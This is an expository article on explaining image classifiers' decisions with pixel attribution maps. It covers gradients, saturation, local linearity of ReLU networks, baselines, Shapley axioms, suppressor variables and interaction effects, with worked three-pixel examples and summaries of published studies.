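# Explaining an image classifier's decisions from its pixels

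## Why a prediction cannot be read off the pixels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "bicycle" or "tumour". Image search, robotics and medical imaging rely on such programs. A pixel explanation accounts for a single decision by giving every pixel a number for how it bears on the result. The numbers, laid over the picture as colours, form an attribution map, also known as a heatmap or saliency map. A radiologist might use one to check whether a program flagged a scan because of a lesion or because of a label in the corner. Researchers have proposed many ways of computing these maps since about 2010, and they still disagree about which maps describe the classifier correctly.

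An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. In the image file each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a grey level. Most classifiers rescale the values to between 0 and 1. The classifier then computes a score for each class, which is higher the better the image fits that class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax function, usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. "Score" here means the number before that step.

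### The linear case

For one kind of classifier there is nothing to explain. A linear classifier stores a weight w for each input value x, plus one constant b (the bias), and computes

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_V x_V

In a linear classifier, each pixel adds its value times its weight to the score, so setting the pixel to zero removes that amount, whatever the values of the other pixels. The score's sensitivity to a pixel, meaning how much the score changes per small change in the pixel, is the weight, which is the same for every image. A list of every pixel's contribution shows the whole computation behind a score.

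In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. They spread the bias evenly over the inputs so that the terms add up to the score. The score still splits into one term per input if each input passes through its own non-linear function before the weighting. It becomes hard to divide between pixels when a non-linear step acts on several of them at once.

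A cat can appear anywhere in a photograph and in any light, so a classifier can't rely on a fixed weight for "cat" at each pixel position. A useful classifier has to compute intermediate quantities, and both the older and newer methods of doing so mix the pixels thoroughly.

### From pixels to score

The Fisher vector classifier was among the strongest methods before deep networks displaced it. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, set out its steps. The program first summarises many small patches of the image, each as a vector l of D numbers called a local descriptor (typically a histogram of edge directions). During training it has fitted a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters to descriptors from the training images. Cluster k has a weight π_k, a mean μ_k and a spread σ_k, and acts as a visual prototype. For a new descriptor the program computes γ_k(l), the degree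 to which l belongs to cluster k. These degrees add up to one over the clusters, which is why the step goes by the name of soft assignment. Each descriptor then yields three kinds of entry per cluster:

- (γ_k(l) − π_k) / √π_k, for how strongly the descriptor belongs to the cluster
- γ_k(l) · ((l − μ_k) / σ_k) / √π_k, for how far it lies from the cluster's mean
- γ_k(l) · ((l − μ_k)² / σ_k² − 1) / √(2π_k), for how that distance compares with the cluster's spread

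That makes (1 + 2D)K numbers per descriptor, or 33,024 with D = 64 and K = 256. The program averages them over all descriptors in the image. Power normalisation then replaces each entry with a root of its absolute value, keeping the sign, and length normalisation divides the vector by its length. A linear classifier turns the result into a score.

The final step is as transparent as any linear classifier, but its inputs are not pixels. Changing one pixel alters every descriptor whose patch covers it. Because the degrees of membership add up to one, increasing one cluster's share reduces the share of others. Taking the root makes a change to an entry near zero matter more than the same change to a large entry. The program also divides by the length of the whole vector, so a patch of sky in one corner rescales the effect of a wheel in another. One such classifier scored boats largely by the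 water beneath them, which could not be seen from its accuracy figures.

Deep neural networks classify images better than Fisher vectors do. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, Bach and colleagues measured a mean average precision of 72.1 per cent for a network and 60.0 per cent for Fisher vectors. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result z. The usual choice has long been the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In a convolutional network, the same small set of weights slides across the image, and pooling steps shrink the grid by taking the average or maximum over small neighbourhoods. The last layer computes plain weighted sums, which are the scores.

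Without the ReLUs, the stack would collapse into one linear classifier, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Average pooling and, once training is over, batch normalisation (a rescaling step) do not change this, as Zimmermann and Loho (2026) point out in *Hidden Monotonicity*. The non-linearity comes from the ReLUs, which are on for some images and off for others, and from maximum pooling, which passes on only the largest value.

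The vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues presented in 2021, mixes pixels differently. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for an image 224 pixels square. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a code for the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a dozen or more blocks of the same design. In each block, an attention step compares every patch vector with every other, converts the similarities into weights that add up to one, and replaces each vector with a weighted sum over all the patches. A small network then processes each vector separately. After the last block, a linear classifier computes the scores from a summary vector. Training fixes the weights in every sum of a convolutional network, but the attention step computes its weights from the image and multiplies them by values that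 also come from the image, so the effect of one patch depends on the others by design.

### Three pixels are enough

A classifier with three pixels and one ReLU already shows most of what goes wrong:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.4·x₃

Take the image (1, 1, 1), and let the black image (0, 0, 0) serve as the baseline, the reference that stands for the absence of every pixel. Switching pixels off gives these scores:

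| Pixels left on | Score |
|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 1.4 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1.4 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1.4 |
| x₃ | 0.4 |
| none | 0 |

Together, x₁ and x₂ contribute 1.0 of the score of 1.4. The gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, is (0, 0, 0.4) at this image, so a gradient map would leave the two most important pixels blank.

One reason is saturation, which happens when the score stops responding to something it still depends on. Once x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, the ReLU outputs zero, and small changes to either pixel don't affect the output. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives a similar example, in which a network's two inputs have zero gradient because together they have switched a ReLU off. Saturation is also common in full-sized networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes an experiment on Inception, an image network from Google, that raised the brightness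 of each picture in steps from black to its real value. For most images, the response had flattened by the time the picture reached a fifth of its real brightness. Softmax squeezes large scores together, which could have explained the flattening, but the scores before softmax levelled off as well. The paper hypothesizes that training causes this, because once the network has learned a feature well, images that contain it lie far from the decision boundary, where the function is flat.

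Redundancy is a separate problem. In the table, removing either x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the score unchanged, because the other is enough. A photograph of a dog may show two eyes, a muzzle, fur and a lead, and if a classifier needs only any two of these, its score will barely change when one disappears. This can happen even when the score has no flat stretch. If the score is the larger of x₁ and x₂ and the image is (1, 0.9), the gradient with respect to x₁ is 1, yet deleting x₁ lowers the score by only 0.1.

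Interaction means that the effect of one pixel depends on the values of others. In the three-pixel example, switching on x₁ adds 1.0 if x₂ is off and nothing if x₂ is on, so x₁ has no single contribution. Other functions produce the opposite error. For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), deleting either pixel removes the whole score, so the two losses add up to 2 for a score of 1. With exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, switching on x₁ raises the output if x₂ is off and lowers it if x₂ is on. A small ReLU network can compute exclusive-or, and *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) shows how that network divides the plane into three regions with a different linear function on each.

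### Linear, but only nearby

Those pieces bring in the remaining cause of opacity. Fix an image x and note which ReLUs are on. An active ReLU multiplies its input by 1 and an inactive one multiplies it by 0, so each layer of ReLUs acts as a diagonal matrix D(x) of ones and zeros. For a network with two hidden layers,

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = W(x)·x + b(x)

where W(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and b(x) collects the terms without x. This is an exact identity, and W(x) is the gradient. As long as no ReLU switches, the network is a linear classifier.

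Reporting weight times pixel value, as in the linear case, would leave out some of the pixels' contributions in the three-pixel example. Around the black image, the weights are (1, 1, 0.4) and the bias is 0. Around (1, 1, 1), the weights are (0, 0, 0.4) and the bias is 1. The identity holds at both places, but in the second, the 1.0 contributed by x₁ and x₂ is in the bias, so neither pixel gets credit for it. An ordinary linear classifier has one bias for all images, but here the bias changes with the image and carries part of the evidence.

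The local form holds throughout a linear region, which is the set of images that share one on-off pattern. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes this region as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. The distance from an image to the nearest wall is the smallest value, over all units, of |z| divided by the length of z's gradient. In the three-pixel example, this distance is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the local form holds for any change to the image smaller than that.

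The regions in which a real network is linear can be very small. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, trained a four-layer network to 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The 10,000 test images fell into 10,000 different regions, and the median distance from an image to the nearest boundary of its region was 0.0006. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one grey level moves the image 0.004, more than six times that distance. A training method that rewards large regions increased the median to 0.0092 without loss of accuracy, but the test images still occupied 9,986 regions.

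The problem gets worse as networks grow. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that in networks trained on the same digits, the average distance to the nearest region boundary stays between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. They also found that the number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to n, far below the exponential theoretical maximum. In many dimensions, that is still a great many regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted 12,817 regions on one flat slice through three images for a digit classifier and 78,178 for a clothing classifier.

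Crossing a wall, however, flips only one unit out of thousands and may hardly change the weights W(x). A better measure is how far an image can change before the local linear form predicts the outcome wrongly. This also works for vision transformers, which have no walls because they use smooth functions instead of ReLUs. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested seven trained image encoders (the part of a model that turns the image into a feature vector), including convolutional networks and transformers. They added random changes of growing size to 1,000 photographs and recorded when the feature vector moved by 10 per cent more or less than the gradient predicts, or in a clearly different direction. The median photograph reached that point when its pixels had changed by an average of 0.05 to 0.31 of a grey level, depending on the encoder. For comparison,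 rounding an image to whole grey levels, as a camera does when it saves an ordinary file, introduces an error of about 0.29 of a grey level.

The class scores behave similarly. The DeepFool algorithm uses a linear approximation of the scores around an image to find the smallest change that should alter the predicted label. If the approximation were exact, the first step would always change the label. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the first step changed the label on 8.5 to 39.4 per cent of images, with a typical step of about a tenth of a grey level. In the median case, the gap between the two labels' scores moved by 66 to 94 per cent of the predicted amount. The gradient gives a fair idea of the direction of change very close to the image, but its estimate of the amount gets worse with distance.

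There is some evidence that training can smooth the network's function. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, kept training long after accuracy had levelled off and saw the walls move away from the images and gather near the decision boundary. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, offer a consistent theoretical result, that the density of walls near the data limits how much the function can vary there. But Humayun and colleagues worked with fairly small networks and counted walls. Szymkowiak and colleagues followed a modern convolutional network through 128 passes over ImageNet and found that the range of the linear prediction shrank from more than 13 grey levels to 0.17. Their result applies more directly to explaining the output of an ordinary photograph classifier.

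### Grainy gradients

Maps of the raw gradient are typically speckled, probably because the local weights change this quickly. *SmoothGrad* (2017) shows an example in which a gazelle is hard to make out among the bright dots.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) derives one mechanism that makes gradients noisier as networks get deeper. In an untrained ReLU network, a typical image switches on half the units in a layer, and two different images have a quarter of the units on in common. The share of active paths common to both images therefore halves with each layer, and the correlation between their gradients falls as 1/2^L over L layers. At 24 layers, the gradient plotted against the input looks like white noise. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in modern networks, slow the decay to roughly 1/√L when combined with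 batch normalisation. The derivation covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training.

Researchers disagree about what causes the speckle in saliency maps of trained networks. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three explanations from earlier work. The speckle may be accurate, because scattered pixels really do drive the score. It may come from abrupt jumps in the gradient of networks built from ReLUs and max pooling. Or saturation may have flattened the response to the important features, so they don't stand out.

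In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero. The sharper the bend, the more fine-grained detail the gradient maps contained, on four datasets and over ten repetitions each. This detail is therefore a property of the function the network has learned, not just a fault in how the map is drawn. The experiment does not show that a given bright speck marks something the classifier needs, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats that question as open.

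### Having the weights

This opacity remains even when every weight is visible. In the three-pixel example, all the weights are known, but it is still difficult to divide 1.0 between x₁ and x₂. The same is true of a network with fifty million weights, because the weights determine the score for every possible image but not how to divide one image's score among its pixels.

The same function can even have several exact descriptions that suggest different answers. Zimmermann and Loho rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks without negative weights, using the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. Applied to the three-pixel example, this gives

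f = (1 + x₁ + x₂ + 0.4·x₃) − max(1, x₁ + x₂)

At (1, 1, 1) the two parts are 3.4 and 2, so the score is still 1.4. The gradient of the first part is (1, 1, 0.4) and that of the second is (1, 1, 0). Both parts respond to x₁ and x₂, but these responses cancel when the second part is subtracted from the first. The output is the same for every image, but the gradients of the separate parts show pixels that the original gradient left blank. Whether an explanation should show those pixels depends on what it is meant to measure, which cannot be determined from the weights.

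Someone who can reach a model only through an interface receives a label, or perhaps a few probabilities, but not the gradient. Estimating the gradient by changing one input value at a time would take 150,528 extra queries for a single 224-by-224-pixel color image, and many of the differences would be so small that they would be lost when the interface rounds its output.

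## Deciding what a pixel score should mean

At (1, 1, 1), the three-pixel classifier has a gradient of (0, 0, 0.4), while a fair division of its whole score of 1.4 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Both maps are arithmetically correct but measure different things, so nobody can judge whether a map is right without knowing what its numbers are meant to measure.

### Four questions

Let x be the image, x′ the baseline and f the score. For a set S of pixels, let v(S) be the score of the image that takes the pixels in S from x and the rest from x′.

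| Question | Formula | Three-pixel example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: how fast does the score change with pixel i? | ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | (0, 0, 0.4) |
| Removal: how much does the score fall without pixel i? | v(all pixels) − v(all except i) | (0, 0, 0.4) |
| Contribution: what share of the score belongs to pixel i? | φᵢ, where φ₁ + … + φ_V = f(x) − f(x′) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) |
| Sufficiency: which pixels are enough to keep the score at t? | the smallest S with v(S) ≥ t | x₁ alone or x₂ alone, for t = 1 |

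Partial derivatives measure how sensitive the classifier is to changes in the picture. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that these derivatives show which changes would make a photograph more or less car-like to the classifier, but don't explain what in the photograph is evidence for a car.

The formula for contribution fixes only the total. One way to split it among the pixels is to switch them on one at a time, starting from black, and average what each adds over all possible orders. x₁ averages 0.5 because it comes before x₂ in half of the orders. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

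Sufficiency can have several answers, as it does here, and the answer depends on the threshold: to keep the full 1.4, x₃ has to join x₁ or x₂. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, look for a soft version of the smallest set. Their program searches for a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that minimises

‖g(masked image) − g(x)‖² + λα

where g is the output to preserve, α is roughly the share of the image that the mask may keep, and λ is the price of keeping more. The output can be a class probability or one of the network's internal vectors, and the mask for the same photograph changes with that choice. It also changes with the architecture, even when two networks preserve their outputs about equally well.

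The choice of question can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the three-pixel classifier flags scans, x₁ is a label in the corner, and x₂ is the lesion. Removing the label leaves the score at 1.4, so a removal map gives the label no importance. But the label alone would raise the score to 1 on a scan with no lesion, and only the sufficiency question reveals this directly.

### Class, scale and baseline

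Each class has its own score and therefore its own map. People usually explain the predicted class, but when the prediction is wrong, a map for the true class shows what the classifier found in favour of the right answer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the choice of class among the settings that affect the results of tests that alter the image.

The next choice is between the score and the probability. With p_c for the probability of class c after softmax, the two sensitivities are related by

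∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c · (∂f_c/∂xᵢ − Σ_k p_k · ∂f_k/∂xᵢ)

The sum is the pixel's average effect on all the class scores, weighted by their probabilities. A pixel that raises every score equally therefore has no effect on any probability, and a pixel that only lowers the score for "dog" raises the probability of "cat". When p_c is close to 1, the average nearly equals the class's own term, so the whole expression shrinks towards zero. This adds to any saturation already in the network. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attributions on the score before softmax, as do most of the methods it covers. For a yes-or-no classifier that outputs a probability, Bach and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the output, so that zero means undecided, a positive pixel value is evidence for the class and a negative one is evidence against it.

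Many practical questions compare two classes, such as why a classifier chose "wolf" over "husky". The quantity to explain is then the difference between the two classes' scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a rival class has the score g = 0.5·x₂ + 0.4·x₃. The contributions to f are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and those to g are (0, 0.5, 0.4), so the contributions to f − g are (0.5, 0, 0). All three pixels raise the first class's score, but only x₁ raises it more than the rival's.

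The baseline matters at least as much. If we replace black with mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the baseline score is already 1.2, because two half-bright pixels are enough to switch the ReLU off. The contributions become (0, 0, 0.2), so x₁ and x₂ now get no credit, even though the classifier and the image are unchanged. Sarpong and Commey give a similar case with f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1). Each pixel gets half the score with a baseline of (0, 0), but the second pixel gets all of it with a baseline of (1, 0). They consider both answers valid, each for its own comparison.

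Common baselines are a black image, the average training image, a blurred copy of the picture, and many randomly drawn training images, over which the results are averaged. Bach and colleagues argue for an image about which the classifier is undecided, since a classification is a departure from that state. Methods of this kind usually give zero to any pixel that already equals its baseline value, so a baseline of any fixed colour misses the contribution of pixels of that colour, such as the fur of a black cat when the baseline is black.

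### Axioms

Researchers have tried to narrow the choice of method by stating properties that any division of the score should have. One such property, completeness, requires the contributions to add up to f(x) − f(x′). In the three-pixel example, this rules out both the gradient and single removal, whose values sum to 0.4 instead of 1.4. Completeness also guarantees that if the image and the baseline differ in only one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets the credit.

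A map can satisfy completeness and still be odd. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample for a score that is a plain sum of terms, in which the total is divided in proportion to each term's absolute size. If the terms are 3 and −1, the score is 2 and the terms receive 1.5 and 0.5. These shares sum to the score, but a pixel that lowered the score by 1 now appears as evidence for the class.

Linearity excludes this division because it requires the map of a weighted sum of two classifiers to be the same weighted sum of their maps. The separate maps for 3 and −1 are (3, 0) and (0, −1), so the map of their sum must be (3, −1). Linearity also allows a contrast map to be the difference between two class maps.

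The dummy axiom gives zero to any pixel that never affects the score. It rules out dividing 1.4 equally among all the pixels. It even rules out spreading a linear classifier's bias evenly over the inputs, because a pixel with a weight of zero would still receive a share.

Symmetry requires that interchangeable pixels get equal credit. Without it, a method could switch the pixels on from left to right and credit each one with what it added. That gives scores of (1, 0, 0.4). The method is complete and linear and gives dummy pixels zero credit, but x₁ gets more credit than x₂ only because it is switched on first.

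Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same map. Zimmermann and Loho's rewriting of a network as a difference of two parts leaves every output score unchanged, so a method that gave x₁ and x₂ credit in one version and none in the other would violate the axiom. Not everyone needs this axiom, since someone studying how a particular network reaches its result may want the map to depend on the network's internal structure.

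Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that, once the values v(S) are fixed, only one division satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. But v(S) depends on the baseline, and it covers only composites in which each pixel is fully on or fully off. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image, satisfies versions of all five axioms but can give a different result. For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1) with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3), while the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2) because the two pixels are interchangeable on the composites.

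Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object that axioms of this kind are useful sanity checks but don't define what makes an explanation correct. The three-pixel example partly supports their objection, because (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and (0, 0, 0.2) both satisfy the axioms, each with its own baseline.

### Faithful or plausible

A map is faithful if it accurately reflects what the classifier does with the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* requires the map to mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. A map is plausible if it agrees with what a person would point to. In *AI-Generated Images* (2026), for example, survey participants marked the parts of a picture they found telling, and the best explanation method was the one whose maps looked most like their marks.

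If an attribution map of a mammogram misses the lesion, the map may be unfaithful, or the classifier may have ignored the lesion. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) measures the two possibilities separately. The test of whether the classifier uses the lesion involves no attribution map. The experimenters fill in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, record the drop in the classifier's score, and subtract the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

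*There is More to Attention* (2025) takes the opposite view and puts plausibility ahead of other criteria, on the grounds that maps are for people to read. Plausibility is a reasonable demand on how a map looks, but it is a poor test of whether the map is true, since a program that outlines the main object without consulting the classifier would score well. A faithful map can also score badly. In one example from *GLIMPSE* (2025), a model that answers questions about pictures got the answer right, but its map highlighted the surface and lines of a sports court. People had looked at the players instead, though the lines may have been good evidence for the answer.

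One set of human marks also cannot fit every classifier. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several networks to predict how authentic people would find an image. Maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. Some of the disagreement may come from the mapping methods, but if the networks rely on different pixels, faithful maps of them must differ.

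It is also a mistake, though a common one, to read a map as an outline of the object. Samek and colleagues show why with a handwritten 3. A map that marks the whole digit segments it perfectly but doesn't explain why the classifier chose 3 over 8 or 9. The evidence for that choice is in the middle bar and in the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have further strokes. A good explanation of this choice therefore includes some of the blank background. If the digits are white on black, a black baseline hides this part of the explanation, because the empty pixels already have their baseline value.

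A map of pixel scores for one image differs from a list of the features that matter for a class on average. Even in a linear classifier, pixel i contributes wᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which depends on the image. Wheels may be the best sign of a car in general but contribute nothing in a photograph that hides them. Samek and colleagues find that deconvolution, an early method, can fail to separate the two. It takes information about the particular image only from the classifier's output and the pooling steps, so in a network without pooling it produces features typical of the class.

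### Suppressor variables

A more basic objection concerns pixels that the classifier uses even though they carry no information about the label. Haufe and colleagues call these suppressors, a term from statistics. The simplest case has two inputs:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η, f = x₁ − x₂ = z

Here z is the signal, which equals the label (+1 or −1), and η is a disturbance unrelated to it. For example, x₁ could be a patch of tissue under uneven lighting, and x₂ a patch of background that records only the lighting. On its own, x₂ predicts the label no better than chance. But the best classifier subtracts x₂ from x₁, using weights of 1 and −1, so a gradient map gives the two patches equal importance.

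Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed the case where the two inputs share only part of their noise. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear classifier weights the informative input and the suppressor in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, so the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the size of the informative input's. Their formulas show that gradients, Integrated Gradients, the usual forms of Shapley values and several other methods all credit the suppressor. The standard test of faithfulness, which removes an input and measures the loss of accuracy, also credits it, so maps that credit the suppressor would pass the test.

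Haufe and colleagues propose that, at minimum, a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property and argue that people tacitly assume it in most uses of attribution maps. A doctor who sees a map highlight the background may therefore dismiss a sound classifier. An auditor who finds weight on a protected attribute such as sex may conclude that a hiring program discriminates by it, when the program could be subtracting that attribute's influence from other inputs. In photographs, lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the target could act as suppressors.

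The reply is that the classifier does use these pixels, and a map is supposed to describe the classifier. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this choice for Shapley values. One version of v(S) fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, and is true to the model in that a feature the model ignores gets zero. The other averages over values that are likely given the known features, and is true to the data. In an experiment on loans, resetting the features ranked highest by the model-based version lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than resetting those ranked highest by the data-based version. In another experiment, with 40 causal genes hidden among 1,000, the data-based version recovered more of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the use, and that being true to the model suits most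 cases where people want to explain a model. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises this preference because it detaches the model from the setting in which it affects people.

However, Wilming and colleagues show that the data-based version still credits suppressors. It credits x₂ because knowing the lighting makes x₁ more informative.

The disagreement is about what "using a pixel" means. Let z be 1 and η be 3, so that the inputs are 4 and 3 and the score is 1. Editing the file to set x₂ to zero raises the score to 4. Turning off the lamp lowers both inputs by 3 and leaves the score at 1. The classifier's score therefore depends on the pixel but not on the lighting. An attribution map describes edits to the file, so crediting x₂ is correct. But the map can't show that a patch that affects the score also tells the classes apart, because that requires knowledge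 of the data. Haufe and colleagues grant that most methods aim to find the features a model uses, and they object largely to what people conclude from the result.

Some methods try to take that further step. The Pattern approach replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the classifier's output over the training data. In the example, this gives x₁ a positive value and x₂ exactly zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the approach to non-linear classifiers by fitting a linear approximation around one image and computing the covariances over training images near it. It uses the approximation's output instead of the true label, because using the label would explain the task rather than the model. But the map leaves out a pixel whose deletion would quadruple the score, and it can credit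 a pixel that the classifier ignores if that pixel varies along with one the classifier uses.

An experiment with cats and dogs suggests that the problem extends beyond toy examples. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained one group of classifiers with a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of dog pictures and 20 per cent of cat pictures, so that the watermark helped predict the label. A second group was trained with the watermark on half of each class, and a third with no watermark. The first group did learn to use the watermark. Their chance of scoring a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 92 to 79 per cent when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs in the test images. Yet five common explanation methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in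 how strongly the maps marked that area, while the kind of training explained at most 3 per cent.

Some of that highlighting may be faithful. The accuracy of classifiers trained without watermarks fell from 90 to 87 per cent when a watermark appeared, so it must have affected their scores. Classifiers trained with evenly spread watermarks lost less than one percentage point, but their maps still highlighted the watermark. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the pixel values, so their maps don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Even so, a bright watermark in such a map is weak evidence that the classifier learned to rely on it.

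### What one number per pixel leaves out

Even a faithful map with a well-chosen baseline loses information when pixels interact. These three classifiers all have the contributions (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) at (1, 1, 1) with a black baseline:

| Classifier | Fall in score without x₁ | Role of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.4·x₃ | 0 | either is enough |
| 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.4·x₃ | 0.5 | each adds its own half |
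| x₁·x₂ + 0.4·x₃ | 1.0 | both are necessary |

To tell them apart, an explanation has to give values to sets of pixels. The Harsanyi dividend, another idea from game theory, is the part of a set's value that its smaller subsets don't account for. For two pixels it is

d({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

where v(∅) is the baseline's score, here zero. In the table, the dividend of the pair is −1 for the first classifier, 0 for the second and +1 for the third. A negative dividend means that the pixels duplicate each other, and a positive one that they need each other. Dividing every dividend equally among the members of its set gives back the Shapley values. For the first classifier, x₁ has a dividend of 1 by itself and half of −1 from the pair, which makes 0.5. The map keeps the result and loses the parts.

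Listing every dividend is infeasible for real images, since even 196 patches have about 10⁵⁹ subsets. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for a few groups of pixels that act together. The search starts from a pixel with a high Integrated Gradients value and adds others whose second derivative with it, ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, exceeds a threshold. This derivative measures how much changing one pixel alters the score's sensitivity to the other. ReLUs have no useful second derivative, so the method substitutes a smooth approximation. A segmentation program keeps the groups spatially coherent, and for ImageNet photographs the search yields five groups of up to 2,000 values each. The method then calculates one number for each group by moving the image from the baseline to its real values and adding up how strongly the score responds in the direction of that group.

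Mehrotra and colleagues compared H-Sets maps with Integrated Gradients maps by replacing the top-ranked pixels and measuring the loss of accuracy, where a higher score is better. On ImageNet, H-Sets scored 0.34 and Integrated Gradients 0.13 with the VGG network, but the scores were closer with ResNet, at 0.26 and 0.23. On a set of bird photographs, the margins were 0.02 to 0.05.

The method handles only one kind of interaction well. Its axioms forbid negative values and require a group to be worth at least as much as the sum of its parts. In the three-pixel example, x₁ and x₂ are worth 1 each and also 1 as a pair, which breaks the second rule. The search would miss this pair anyway, because the second derivative for two redundant pixels of this kind is never positive. To draw a picture, the program merges the groups into a single map, so the viewer again sees one number per pixel.

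## Computing scores from gradients and path integrals

Sensitivity is the easiest kind of pixel score to compute. A network is a chain of simple steps, and the chain rule gives the derivative of the whole chain as a product of the derivatives of its steps. A program runs the network once, stores the intermediate values, and then works backwards from the network's output score to the pixels, multiplying the derivatives together. This backward pass takes a small multiple of the time needed to run the network, and it gives the derivatives for all 150,528 input values at once.

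In the three-pixel example at (1, 1, 1), the ReLU's input is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the ReLU is off and its derivative is 0. The backward pass multiplies everything that goes through the ReLU by that derivative, so x₁ and x₂ get 0. x₃ bypasses the ReLU and gets 0.4.

### The plain gradient

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a single prediction with the gradient of the class probability. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that input would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly. In one example, the task was to tell *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species using flower measurements. The explanations differed for the two other species because one has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger ones. A ranking of features for the whole data set would show only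 that petal size matters. Baehrens and colleagues also pointed out that the gradient is zero wherever the probability is flat.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a deep network for photographs. Near a given image, the score is roughly wᵀx + b, where w is the gradient. Each pixel has three entries in w, one per colour, and they mapped the largest absolute value of the three. The score is most sensitive to small changes in the pixels with the highest values. To test whether such maps locate objects, they used colour-based segmentation to extend the brightest parts to a whole object and drew a box around it. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this gave an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, but the test measures how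 well the maps find objects rather than how faithful they are to the network.

According to *SmoothGrad*, drawing the map from the absolute values of the gradients gives clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. A few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, so the map may come out almost entirely black unless the program caps them, for instance at the 99th percentile.

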